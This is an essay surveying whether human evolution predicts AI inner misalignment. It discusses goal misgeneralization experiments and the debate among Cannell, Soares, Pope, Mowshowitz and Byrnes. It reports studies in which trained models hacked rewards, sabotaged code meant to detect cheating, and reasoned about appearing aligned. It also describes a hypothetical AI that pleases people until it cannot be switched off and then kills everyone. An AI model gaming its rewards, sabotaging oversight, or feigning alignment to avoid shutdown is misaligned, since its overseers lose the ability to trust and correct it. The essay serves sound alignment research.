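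In these early experiments in tiny worlds, the experimenters wrote the reward into the agent, so what it was learning to pursue was never in doubt. This is an important limitation of the experiments as a model of inner misalignment. Trying every reward also becomes impractical in larger problems. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to improve the reward gradually during the agent's life. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) continues this line of work, on the grounds that all practical agents have limited computing power and data.

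### Simulated evolution of learners

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let goals evolve. Their simulated creatures lived in a world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks. An action network chose its moves, and an evaluation network rated how good its situation was. The creature became more likely to repeat a move if the rating rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. The creature inherited both networks, but only the action network changed during its life. The evaluation network therefore worked like a set of inborn likes and dislikes, which spread if the behavior creatures learned from them helped them survive and breed.

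Ackley and Littman reported that populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, but they gave no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each type, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. They also tested creatures that used short lists of weighted rules instead of neural networks.

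| Average number of steps until the population died out | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps. The original ranking holds up, but most of the benefit came from learning. Adding evolution to learning gained only 6% with neural networks and 11% with rule lists, and neural networks that evolved without learning did slightly worse than random movement. The 2,000-step limit may hide some of evolution's contribution, since it gives inherited likes and dislikes little time to improve.

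Ackley and Littman's creatures could sense their own health and energy, which made it fairly easy to evolve a sensible way of evaluating their situation. The agents in Batali and Grundy's *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) had no such senses. In some of the simulated worlds, they still evolved fairly accurate ways of judging what was good for their fitness. But these judgements were systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved behaviour, for instance by making an important feature of the world easier to learn. This supports Cannell, because the agents often did better with goals that misrepresented fitness than they would have with an accurate copy of it.

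Learning can help an agent even when selection doesn't reward what the agent learns. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes agents that researchers selected for finding food. During their lives, some of the agents also learned to predict what they would sense after their next move. The researchers didn't select for good predictions, and the agents didn't pass on what they had learned. Populations that learned to predict still became better at finding food than populations that didn't learn, and they improved faster.

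One story about Ackley's creatures suggests that, even in a toy world, individuals can do better while their population is smaller. According to *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's popular book *Out of Control*, Ackley noticed that his evolved creatures were ignoring some resources, and he edited their genes to make them use these resources. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any earlier ones, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is an anecdote without published numbers, but it fits the theory that selection for individual success can shrink a population.

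### A learned goal that fails after training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that learned the wrong goal from the right reward, which did not happen in any of the experiments above. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent got its reward only for reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

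The maze agent that learned to head for red doors was a hypothetical example that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. CoinRun is a real case of the same failure, because running to the right-hand end of the training levels worked as well as heading for the coin.

Another of their games resembles the human case more closely. The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Keys were a useful proxy while they were scarce, much like sweetness for humans.

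The CoinRun failure became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, and even 2% made a clear difference. That remedy requires knowing which two goals coincided in training, which is easy with a coin and a wall but may be hard with an AI that does many kinds of work. The experiment also shows only what the agent did, so it can't easily distinguish an agent that runs right out of habit from one that plans how to reach the right-hand end.

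### What language models learn from narrow training

Recent studies have looked for similar effects in large language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to their main set of questions were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Almost none of the original model's answers were misaligned. In a version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases with newer models.

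In a control experiment, the researchers used the same kind of insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. The effect disappeared. Training had rewarded nearly the same output both times, but the model generalized from it very differently, apparently because writing insecure code for a teacher doesn't suggest bad intentions.

In that study the researchers chose the bad examples themselves. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) came closer to ordinary AI development. It studied reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a program can exit with a signal that means "success" before any test has run. The Anthropic researchers first taught a model about such tricks, mostly through invented documents,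 and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to them.

The model learned to cheat, and other kinds of misbehaviour increased at the same time, although nothing in the training rewarded them. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear aligned.

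The researchers tested several remedies. Preventing the cheating worked. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, a failure under distribution shift. More varied safety training worked better. The most surprising remedy was a line in the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

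This failure differs from CoinRun's because the coding tests were a flawed outer objective, and the model did very well on them by cheating. Only the sabotage and deception went beyond what the training had selected for. The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and taught the model how to exploit them, so their percentages don't show how often ordinary training has such results. The added line is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that the outer objective alone did not determine what the model learned to pursue. It left the scoring rule and the cheating almost unchanged but greatly changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

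## What human success would imply for an AI with different goals

Both sides may be right about the facts. Most people don't aim to spread their genes, yet the human population has reached eight billion. An AI developer could find this reassuring, because humans did well by evolution's standard without making it their goal, or alarming, because the most capable agents evolution has produced don't care about what it selected for. Which reaction makes sense depends on what the human example is meant to show.

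### Four claims about trained agents

In a comment on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Steven Byrnes separated four claims that people tend to run together. In each of them, a learning algorithm trains an agent with a reward for X:

1. The agent will not necessarily want X.
2. The agent cannot possibly want X.
3. If nobody makes a special effort to ensure alignment, the agent will fail catastrophically to achieve X at all, with a probability that Byrnes leaves blank.
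4. If the agent ends up wanting Y, which isn't quite X but is closely related to it, the agent will still bring about a lot of X.

Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Both are about what an agent wants, so the size of the human population has no bearing on either. A man who understands genetic fitness but ignores an easy way to increase it shows that an agent need not want its reward, while a man who devotes his life to increasing his own genetic fitness shows that an agent can want it.

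Byrnes still finds the human example useful against people who believe that reinforcement learning can't produce a misaligned agent. They can dismiss the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin, as too simple to understand what its trainers were rewarding, but that objection doesn't apply to people who have studied evolution. Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on coding tests is now similar evidence that doesn't rely on biology, since a model that reasons about how to appear aligned must have some idea of what its trainers want.

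Human abundance is evidence about the probability of catastrophic failure. Byrnes agrees with Cannell that humans today are clearly doing better than catastrophic failure. He thinks Soares would put the probability for AI at around 90% but no higher, and his own guess is about 50% for the kind of AI he expects people to build. If you give even odds to two views, that processes like evolution fail nine times in ten and that they fail half the time, a single success should move you to five to one in favour of the second, because it makes success five times as likely. That is a large shift, but it is smaller if failed species leave nobody behind to ask the question. It also applies to AI only as far as AI training resembles evolution, and Byrnes thinks the resemblance is too loose for the human case to help estimate the probability for AI.

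Human abundance is most relevant to whether wanting something close to the reward is enough. People pursued food, safety, sex, status and children, and their numbers grew enormously. But this is only one pairing of a reward with a goal close to it, tested only with the abilities people have had so far. Byrnes can think of pairings that might turn out well, but he is sure that many others would fail spectacularly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once somebody aims at it. An agent that can invent new technology and reshape itself and the world can reach many more situations in which pursuing the goal does not achieve what was rewarded.

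### A weak conclusion and a strong one

In the comments on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala distinguished a weak and a strong conclusion from human evolution. The weak conclusion is that a behaviour can continue after it stops serving its original purpose, so trainers whose AI does what they want during training have no particular reason to expect the same in very different circumstances. The strong conclusion is that humans now do things that have nothing to do with fitness, so an AI will probably depart from its intended goal until its behaviour is unrecognizable. The size of the sharp left turn is unknown under the weak conclusion and catastrophic under the strong one.

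Sotala accepts the weak conclusion but rejects the strong one. Most people still want children and look after them, so a goal that selection favoured has survived a large change in circumstances. He thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about their offspring than selecting them for fitness. The AI's concern for human values might even be more robust than people's concern for children, because selection gave people many competing desires, while developers could train an AI for one goal from the start.

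A commenter replied that the weak conclusion is "the only and sufficient argument" for inner misalignment and a very sharp left turn. They described an AI that wants to make tiny metallic squiggles. As long as people can switch it off, it makes them happy so that they won't. When they no longer can, it kills everyone and makes squiggles. Its behaviour changes completely, although its goal stays the same.

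The commenter added that some drives specify behaviour much more closely than others. The drive to blink specifies almost exactly what to do, while curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work that out, so the behaviour they produce can change very quickly. For nearly all of human history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people learned to manufacture vaccines, set up international organizations and wiped out smallpox. They were acting on much older drives, though it might have looked as if humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

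Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood this. Many had lost relatives to disease and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He argued that if an AI extended its drives to new situations in such a recognizable way, people would generally be happy with the result.

The ancient villagers in this comparison correspond to an earlier version of the AI, not to its makers. They approve of the doctors because they share the doctors' drives, and an earlier version of the squiggle-maker would approve of squiggles for the same reason. Stable drives in an AI are good news only if they are the drives its makers wanted, and good behaviour in training doesn't establish that they are.

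The weak conclusion is enough to justify caution about powerful AI, but not confidence in disaster. An engineer who has no idea whether a bridge can carry a lorry should keep lorries off it, but shouldn't infer from that ignorance that the chance of collapse is 90%.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts even less from the human case, only that a selection process can produce an agent whose goal isn't to satisfy the selection criterion as well as possible. One of the essay's readers restated the rest of the argument without mentioning evolution. The reader argued that training a large network until it scores well doesn't reveal how it gets its score, so nobody can safely infer how it will behave in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. Human abundance can't refute this version, which doesn't depend on humans, but it does count against the strong conclusion, which relies on humans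 having departed from fitness altogether.

### Two ways to translate human success

Cannell compares the AI industry and the economy around it to evolution, human goals to genetic fitness, and AIs to human brains. Brains were slightly misaligned with genes, yet the genes ended up with vastly more copies. Cannell infers that if technology develops in a way similar enough to genetic evolution, a slightly misaligned AI would greatly increase what humans value rather than wipe out humanity.

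He offered a simple geometric model in the comments on Sotala's post. One arrow points in the direction people want the world to go, and another points in the direction an AI takes it. The length of the AI's arrow is its power, and the angle between the arrows is its misalignment. The benefit to people is the length multiplied by the cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so an AI that moves the world ten units moves it five units in the direction people want. If the AI becomes ten times as powerful and the angle stays the same, it does ten times as much good. More power does harm only if the angle is above 90 degrees.

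A critic objected that the angle doesn't stay the same. A powerful agent has new options, and among these its goal may be no more related to its makers' goal than a random goal would be. Cannell replied that the arrows were only an illustration, that every agent fails in some imaginable environment, and that an agent should be judged by how much good it does in the real one. He compared himself to someone who sees 0, 1, 3, 7 and infers the rule 2ᴺ − 1, which makes the next number 15. He said his critics reject the rule because they predict that the next number will be 31.

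Soares draws a very different lesson from the human case. He claims that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every illness. They expect most parents would eventually want it. They argue that an AI that cared about friendliness would likewise invent things that are to friendliness what contraception and children without DNA are to fitness. It might fill the world with simple programs that compliment each other.

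The treatment is a doubtful example of failure by evolution's standard, because the children might still pass on their traits. Contraception is a better example. Both translations can fit the facts, because Cannell translates the position humans have reached, while Soares translates the position he expects them to reach with much better technology. An AI could therefore do a great deal of good for years, as Cannell predicts, and later produce the future that Soares fears.

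One of Cannell's critics argued that the future of human genes now depends on what people choose to do with them, and that a developer could likewise lose control of an AI. If the developer then found that the AI considered it reasonable to one day take an action that would destroy everything of value, the critic would be extremely worried, even if the AI's results so far were excellent. Another critic asked what would follow if interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, revealed an AI plotting to kill its makers. Cannell agreed that this would be valid evidence and objected only to treating predictions as evidence. His rule therefore allows developers to judge an AI by its goals as well as its results.

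Cannell's translation also leaves out how much damage one failure can do. He argues that evolution tries out many individuals at once, that most of them can fail, and that only the most successful matter. Developers likewise build on their best models. But a childless person does no harm to other people's children, and a species in which one person in 1,000 has no children hardly differs from one in which everybody does. A single AI with enough power, however, might harm everyone. If developers release 1,000 such systems, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

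### A proxy that works over ordinary options

An example shows how both translations can start from the same record. Suppose an AI runs a care home. Its makers want the residents to be well, but in training it learned the goal of getting cheerful reports from the residents. At first it has only the first option in the table, and it gains another at each stage as it becomes more capable. It always chooses the option that brings the most cheerful reports.

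| Newest option | Cheerful reports per week | Residents' wellbeing (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 20 | 3 |
| Improve the food | 30 | 4 |
| Hire more carers | 40 | 6 |
| Arrange visits and outings | 50 | 7 |
| Give residents a drug that makes them say they are happy | 100 | 1 |

Over the first four options, cheerful reports are an excellent proxy for wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.99, and wellbeing rises every time the AI becomes more capable. But when the drug becomes available, the AI chooses the worst option in the table.

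The first four rows don't show that this will happen. If the fifth option were a cure for dementia, it might also bring 100 cheerful reports a week but raise wellbeing to 9. Predicting the fifth row requires knowing why the proxy worked in the first four. Residents gave cheerful reports because they felt well, which would still be true with the cure but not with the drug. Cannell's number sequence has the same weakness, because a rule that fits four numbers is a good guide to the fifth only if the same process produces it.

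Now suppose the AI also cares about wellbeing itself, and one point of wellbeing is worth *w* cheerful reports to it. Outings then score 50 + 7*w* and the drug scores 100 + *w*. The AI rejects the drug only if 6*w* is greater than 50, so *w* must be above about 8.3. If *w* is 5, the AI cares about the residents' wellbeing but still gives them the drug, because the drug scores 105 and outings score 85. If a stronger drug brought 1,000 cheerful reports, *w* would have to be above 158.

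This may be why Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs caring about people a little would not help much. They discuss a hypothetical in which AIs take almost all the resources in the universe, spend them on something pointless, and perhaps keep a few humans on a small preserve. They consider even this a very bad plan, and they expect something far worse. A commenter on Soares's post wrote that the difference between a 10⁻¹⁸ share of the possible value and none at all is "basically nothing", though not literally nothing. That may be true of the universe as a whole, but the people on the preserve would otherwise be dead.

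Soares explains this by arguing that the best option by any standard is often extreme, and that concepts which agree in ordinary cases tend to differ at the extremes. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a version of this idea "value fragility", which he defines as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. He thinks this claim lies behind a common assumption that people are doomed if they get the values of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) even slightly wrong.

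TurnTrout, a commenter on Soares's post, suspected that this reasoning proves too much. He imagined a copy of himself who differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month. He thought it would be strange to expect a disaster for one of them if the other became immensely powerful.

The care home example suggests why the coffee is harmless. If the AI stops caring about cheerful reports once it gets 60 a week, the drug scores only 60 + *w*, however strong it is, and the AI rejects it when *w* is above about 1.7. The desire for coffee also has a limit, because forty dollars a month satisfies it and leaves everything else for the goals that the two copies share. So a small difference in goals need not be fatal, but it becomes dangerous if the AI always wants more of something its makers don't care about, or if its goals leave out something they do care about. Soares's point about extremes doesn't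 show which kind of difference training is likely to produce.

Developers can also limit what an AI is able to do, whereas nothing during human evolution kept people from inventing contraception. Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a critique of a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes an approach that aims to control both the motivations of AIs and their options, so that people can safely use their labour. In the care home, this could mean locking the medicine cupboard. The residents would then get their outings even from an AI with the wrong goal, as long as it couldn't open the lock.

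### Goals that help with almost anything

Perhaps humans did well by evolution's standard because that standard is easy to meet by accident. Whatever people want, it helps to be alive, healthy and well fed, and a species whose members are all three tends to grow in number. Human welfare may be harder to achieve by accident. An AI whose goal is to make squiggles needs to keep running and to have energy and materials, but it doesn't need people to be happy. If this is right, an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them badly off, even though humans did well by evolution's standard without caring about it.

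This argument fits survival very well but births less well, because a fifth child seldom helps parents pursue goals such as painting or getting rich. Children have sometimes been useful to their parents in other ways, as in the farming families that Sotala describes, whose children could start work early. In rich countries today, children are expensive and earn their parents almost nothing. Part of humanity's past success therefore depended on children being useful to their parents, and that part has faded as children have become less useful.

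The population also grew partly because many people want something close to fitness for its own sake. Parents who nurse a severely ill child usually don't expect repayment, and many couples still have children at great expense. The argument from generally useful goals therefore weakens Cannell's evidence but doesn't remove it.

Human welfare can also be useful to an AI, at least for a time. Soares considers it wishful thinking to hope that an AI would become fair, honest and cooperative for the same reasons people did, because it is surrounded by intelligent creatures who treat it well only if they can understand and trust it. He thinks this hope misunderstands where people's niceness came from. Large families became less common when parents no longer needed their children's work on the farm, and an AI that treats people well only because it needs them may similarly stop when it can manage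 without them. Even if it still needs them, it might keep them as people keep cattle, in large numbers but not necessarily in good conditions.

A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that selection tends to correct departures from fitness over generations, but no similar process automatically pulls an AI back towards what is good for people. Cannell replied that ideas and technologies evolve too, and that the people who build AI have values that come from millennia of cultural evolution.

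This argument has some merit, because customers abandon AI products that serve them badly. But the market favours AIs that people like and buy, and popularity and sales are another proxy for human welfare. Market pressure also works only while people are free to choose a different product.

In the same exchange, Cannell mentioned that AI could aim to increase people's power to get what they want, which is a simpler target than the whole of human values. Power is useful for almost any human goal, so developers would not have to list everything people care about. Training would still have to produce an AI that wanted people to have power, because the simpler target would not make human power useful to the AI.

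Very different values can also lead to the same fitness. A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* worried that rerunning human evolution under similar pressures might produce different values that did equally well. For example, one intelligent species might fill its planet through curiosity and kindness, and another through obedience and conquest. Even a training process as successful as human evolution, by Cannell's measure, might therefore produce an AI whose values people would hate.

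TurnTrout drew a more hopeful lesson in the discussion of Soares's post. Soares had argued that human values are harder to transmit than a concern for fitness because they are much more complex. TurnTrout answered that how complex values are depends on what is learning them, and that human brains evidently acquire human values without much trouble. But those brains learn in human bodies, usually among people who already have the values.

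### Whether the argument condemns our own descendants

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Robin Hanson summarizes their argument roughly as follows. If you know that selection or training produced a mind, you still know little about what it will want in other circumstances. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want when they are far more powerful, and they would kill us to get most of the things they might want.

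Hanson objects that the same reasoning applies to our descendants, because selection and culture will change them too. He imagines a future with a small group of creatures that resemble us and a much larger, more powerful group that has changed. We can't predict what the larger group will want, so by this reasoning we should expect it to kill the smaller one, and we should try to prevent any changed descendants from existing. Hanson takes this as a sign that the argument is flawed.

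Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it might change much faster. He answered that culture can also change human values quickly, and that he doesn't see why the number of years should matter rather than how much the creatures involved experience. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture makes people very pliable.

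The claim that human desires are harder to reshape seems stronger than Hanson allows. If Sotala is right that people in the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox, people thousands of years apart share many underlying drives, even if they would find each other's customs shocking. Unless genetic engineering changes human brains, people born in 2300 will have brains much like ours, and they will grow up with other people. An AI may learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but it doesn't have a human brain or a human childhood.

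A commenter on Hanson's review argued instead that joy and other valuable things last because beings who value them deliberately create others who value them too. Similarly, a competent engineer can change a car's design without ruining its engine, even though random changes to the blueprint would ruin it and most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine at all.

This protects descendants whose parents and teachers successfully pass on what they value, but not those whose values result from centuries of unguided cultural change. Hanson is right that the argument also applies to the second group, though some people would accept this and worry about cultural change too. Hanson also complains more broadly that people who worry about AI seek too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith found parts of this complaint implausible but thought it identified a real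 discomfort.

The comparison with engines can also support Hanson's side. AI developers choose their training data and rewards, so they are not just banging iron together, even if they understand their models much less well than an engineer understands an engine. Hanson doubts that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later, and that people can influence an AI only at the start. There might be a long period in which people see how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like, which nobody could do for early humans.

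## How far human evolution resembles AI training

Critics of the evolution argument say AI training differs from natural selection in several ways, including that developers can monitor and correct their systems. Most accept that both processes select behaviour by an outer objective without directly installing a goal, but they think this similarity is too limited to support a forecast about AI.

### The two processes part by part

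An AI model is a network of artificial neurons, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the neurons affect one another. Training usually changes the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error on the current examples, then moves it a little in that direction.

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2 and the correct output is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2, and its squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so raising *w* will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and the squared error has fallen to 5.76.

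Natural selection works by trial and error, without a gradient to guide it. Mutations change genes at random, and some of the resulting variants spread. Trial and error would work fairly well in a network with one weight, because half of all small changes would go in the right direction. In a network with a billion weights, a random change to all of them would mix helpful and harmful changes in nearly equal numbers, whereas gradient descent picks a helpful direction for each weight.

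One participant in the debate argued that evolution and AI training are mathematically close, because under simplifying assumptions many small rounds of mutation and selection approximate gradient descent. Another doubted that the similarity goes much beyond the fact that both make local improvements and involve chance.

| | Human evolution | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes, which shape brains indirectly | The weights of the network that does the thinking |
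| What gives feedback | Survival and reproduction | A score that developers choose |
| How often | About once a generation | After each batch of examples |
| What carries over | Genes and, in humans, culture | All the weights, from each step to the next |
| Who can intervene | Nobody | Developers, who can test the model, change the data or start again |

The top row matters most to the critics. A brain learns for decades after its genome has helped to build it, and evolution can't directly correct what it learns. When a child develops a passion for trains that will never help it reproduce, selection can act only through the number of descendants the child and its kin leave.

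### Pope on culture and the human surge

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks these differences explain both why human abilities surged and why people don't pursue genetic fitness. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. The outer process changes genes a little in each generation. The inner process is each animal's learning during its life, and almost all of what it learns is lost when it dies.

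Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, but no other species accumulates nearly as much knowledge as humans do. Once people could pass on much of what they had learned, each generation started where the last one had stopped.

Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture permanently, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. These are rough guesses, and an update to a brain is hard to compare with an update to a gene pool, but even large errors would not close the gap.

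On this account, human abilities surged because culture stopped evolution from wasting billions of steps of learning in every generation, not because brains suddenly became much more general. AI training wastes far less, because developers put most of their computing power into one large run and the weights keep what the model has learned so far.

Each new model may start from scratch, which wastes what earlier models learned. Pope answers that each leading model used far more computing power than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their computation perfectly would add little.

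He argues that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training ignored human values, give it roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars explode because insane space clowns fitted them with landmines as hubcaps, a case that teaches other carmakers only to avoid doing the same.

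In a separate argument about goals, Pope says that a child born in Stockholm today and a forager child are products of two different training runs. The Stockholm child was never a forager, and her brain learned from supermarkets and schools from the start. This differs from the usual description of human evolution as training in the ancestral environment followed by deployment in the modern one. In the maze example, it would be like training one agent in mazes with red doors and a new agent in mazes with blue doors, then finding that they behave differently. We would learn little from that about how an agent trained on red doors behaves when the doors turn blue.

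This makes the human case a weaker example of distribution shift, but it is still one. The Stockholm child inherited a liking for sweetness that selection had shaped in people without supermarkets. Adults also meet new situations after most of their learning is over. Women who were 30 when the contraceptive pill appeared had grown up without it, and many took it.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest on views about AI run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which prompted a reply from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, focuses on two ways Pope himself thought AI abilities could still rise very quickly. AIs might contribute to AI research, and they might gather new training data themselves. Mowshowitz considers both very similar to culture, in which humans work out how to teach each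 other and prepare better material for their children to learn from.

Pope had noticed the resemblance but expected a smaller jump, because neither route would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than the last. He also expected both routes to allow experiments along the way. Mowshowitz asks why the jump should be small. If an AI could do a human researcher's work at computer speed, with many copies working in parallel, research might speed up by orders of magnitude. Even if this took several years, it would be abrupt compared with the centuries of industrial civilization or the millennia of farming before it.

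He also objects to Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human case. In his view, it doesn't matter whether a developer creates an inner learner deliberately. The figure of billions also seems arbitrary, because an inner learner only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters. Supervision might not help either. Selection supervises human culture to some extent. For example, monks and nuns have no children, which limits how far monastic life can spread from parents to children. But this supervision worked better when culture changed slowly, and cultures with very low birth rates can now spread much faster than selection can respond.

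Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't reassure Mowshowitz. If people's values depend so much on what they happen to learn from, an AI's values may depend just as heavily on its data and training methods, which developers keep changing as they build more capable models.

Mowshowitz's most general objection is that human history does count as evidence about AI. He imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Learning of such a history would surely make anyone less worried about AI, so the actual history should make us at least somewhat more worried.

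The logic is sound for someone who knows only how things turned out, but knowing why can cancel much of its force. A leak in your neighbour's roof is a reason to check your own, unless you learn that a fallen tree caused it and there are no trees near your house. Pope thinks he has found a similar explanation, a cause that was present in human evolution but is absent from AI training. One of his defenders added that Mowshowitz's imaginary history may not be possible, given how selection and learning work, in which case we learn nothing from the fact that it didn't happen.

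Mowshowitz had also suggested that if EVO-Inc. dominated the car market, its landmines would be evidence about how far to trust corporations in general. Pope answered, in the discussion of Mowshowitz's reply, that this misses the point of the example, which was to describe two situations that look alike but have completely different causes. Evolution isn't a human organization, so its failures are not evidence about how human organizations fail.

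Pope's argument about the past is the stronger one, since the accumulation of culture explains a great deal of the human surge. But his conclusion that evolution is no evidence at all also requires that AI development contain no comparable reserve of learning that some new method could release, and his own two routes leave open the possibility that it does. A commenter later asked whether models that reason at length before answering have brought training closer to evolution. Such a model may write thousands of words before it gets a single score, and most of what it works out along the way is lost unless the update to its weights captures it.

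### Training as a lifetime of learning

Steven Byrnes had proposed a different comparison two years before Pope's essay. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, asks how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about almost any subject. He takes the evolution analogy to make three claims:

- An outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner algorithm, as evolution searched for the human brain.
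- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the programmers don't understand what it has designed.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI, and works without the outer one, as people can answer a question without waiting for their species to evolve.

Byrnes expected AGI to fit two of these at most. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and then built wings, instead of breeding machines over many generations. Likewise, people wrote every major learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes thinks this makes sense because an automated search has to run its candidates an enormous number of times. That takes little compute when the candidates are programs that label pictures, but far too much when each is a learning algorithm that itself needs weeks on a supercomputer. Learning algorithms also rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out.

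He therefore replaces evolution with the programmers in the comparison. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Humans | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the program |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

The choice of analogy changes what the human case can show. If evolution is the analogue of AI training, the outer objective was genetic fitness, which people turned out not to want. Byrnes's analogy takes the outer objective to be whatever the brain treats as reward, such as sweetness, warmth or approval, and people want many of those things. One critic of Soares used ice cream to make this point. People eat it, their brains register a reward, and they come to like it. This route from training to goal is much less mysterious than the one in the evolution analogy.

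Another participant accepted this comparison but argued that most of the worry remains. They imagined a designer called Ev, who builds the first humans on the savannah and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them sensible inborn rewards and penalties, tests them in local conditions, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, people are exploring video-game worlds without leaving the house, worrying about the position of Jupiter, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev could not have predicted much of this, even though she chose every reward herself.

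The story answers the complaint that evolution had no designer, but Ev left for 100,000 years, and developers who kept checking would notice the video games quite early. Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems however people build AGI, and doesn't present his comparison as good news.

Language models also fit the older analogy better than his table suggests. People write the training code, but gradient descent determines how the model turns a question into an answer, and developers understand only parts of the result. Byrnes allowed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had in a sense discovered a learning algorithm, because its later layers could use what its earlier layers had learned from the input text. He didn't think this kind of learning alone would be enough for AGI.

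### Training as breeding

If the main difference is that developers can choose what to reward, animal breeding may be a closer match to AI training than wild evolution or childhood. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, suggested this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin*. He calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for machine learning and asks what would happen if somebody bred humans for friendliness and for corrigibility, which means accepting correction and control.

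Christiano thinks such humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. But in the same essay he writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately taking control from humanity, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that rewarding an AI for something doesn't generally make it want that reward.

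*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* tests the idea on dogs, which people actually bred for their behaviour towards humans. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Judging dogs by whether they maximize their genetic fitness would ignore what breeders selected for.

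But the essay expresses less confidence about a dog with superhuman intelligence. Such a dog might prefer owners who loved it more deeply and played with it more than any human could, and might fill the world with them at our expense. Dogs' friendliness towards humans may be a proxy for something that humans provide only moderately well.

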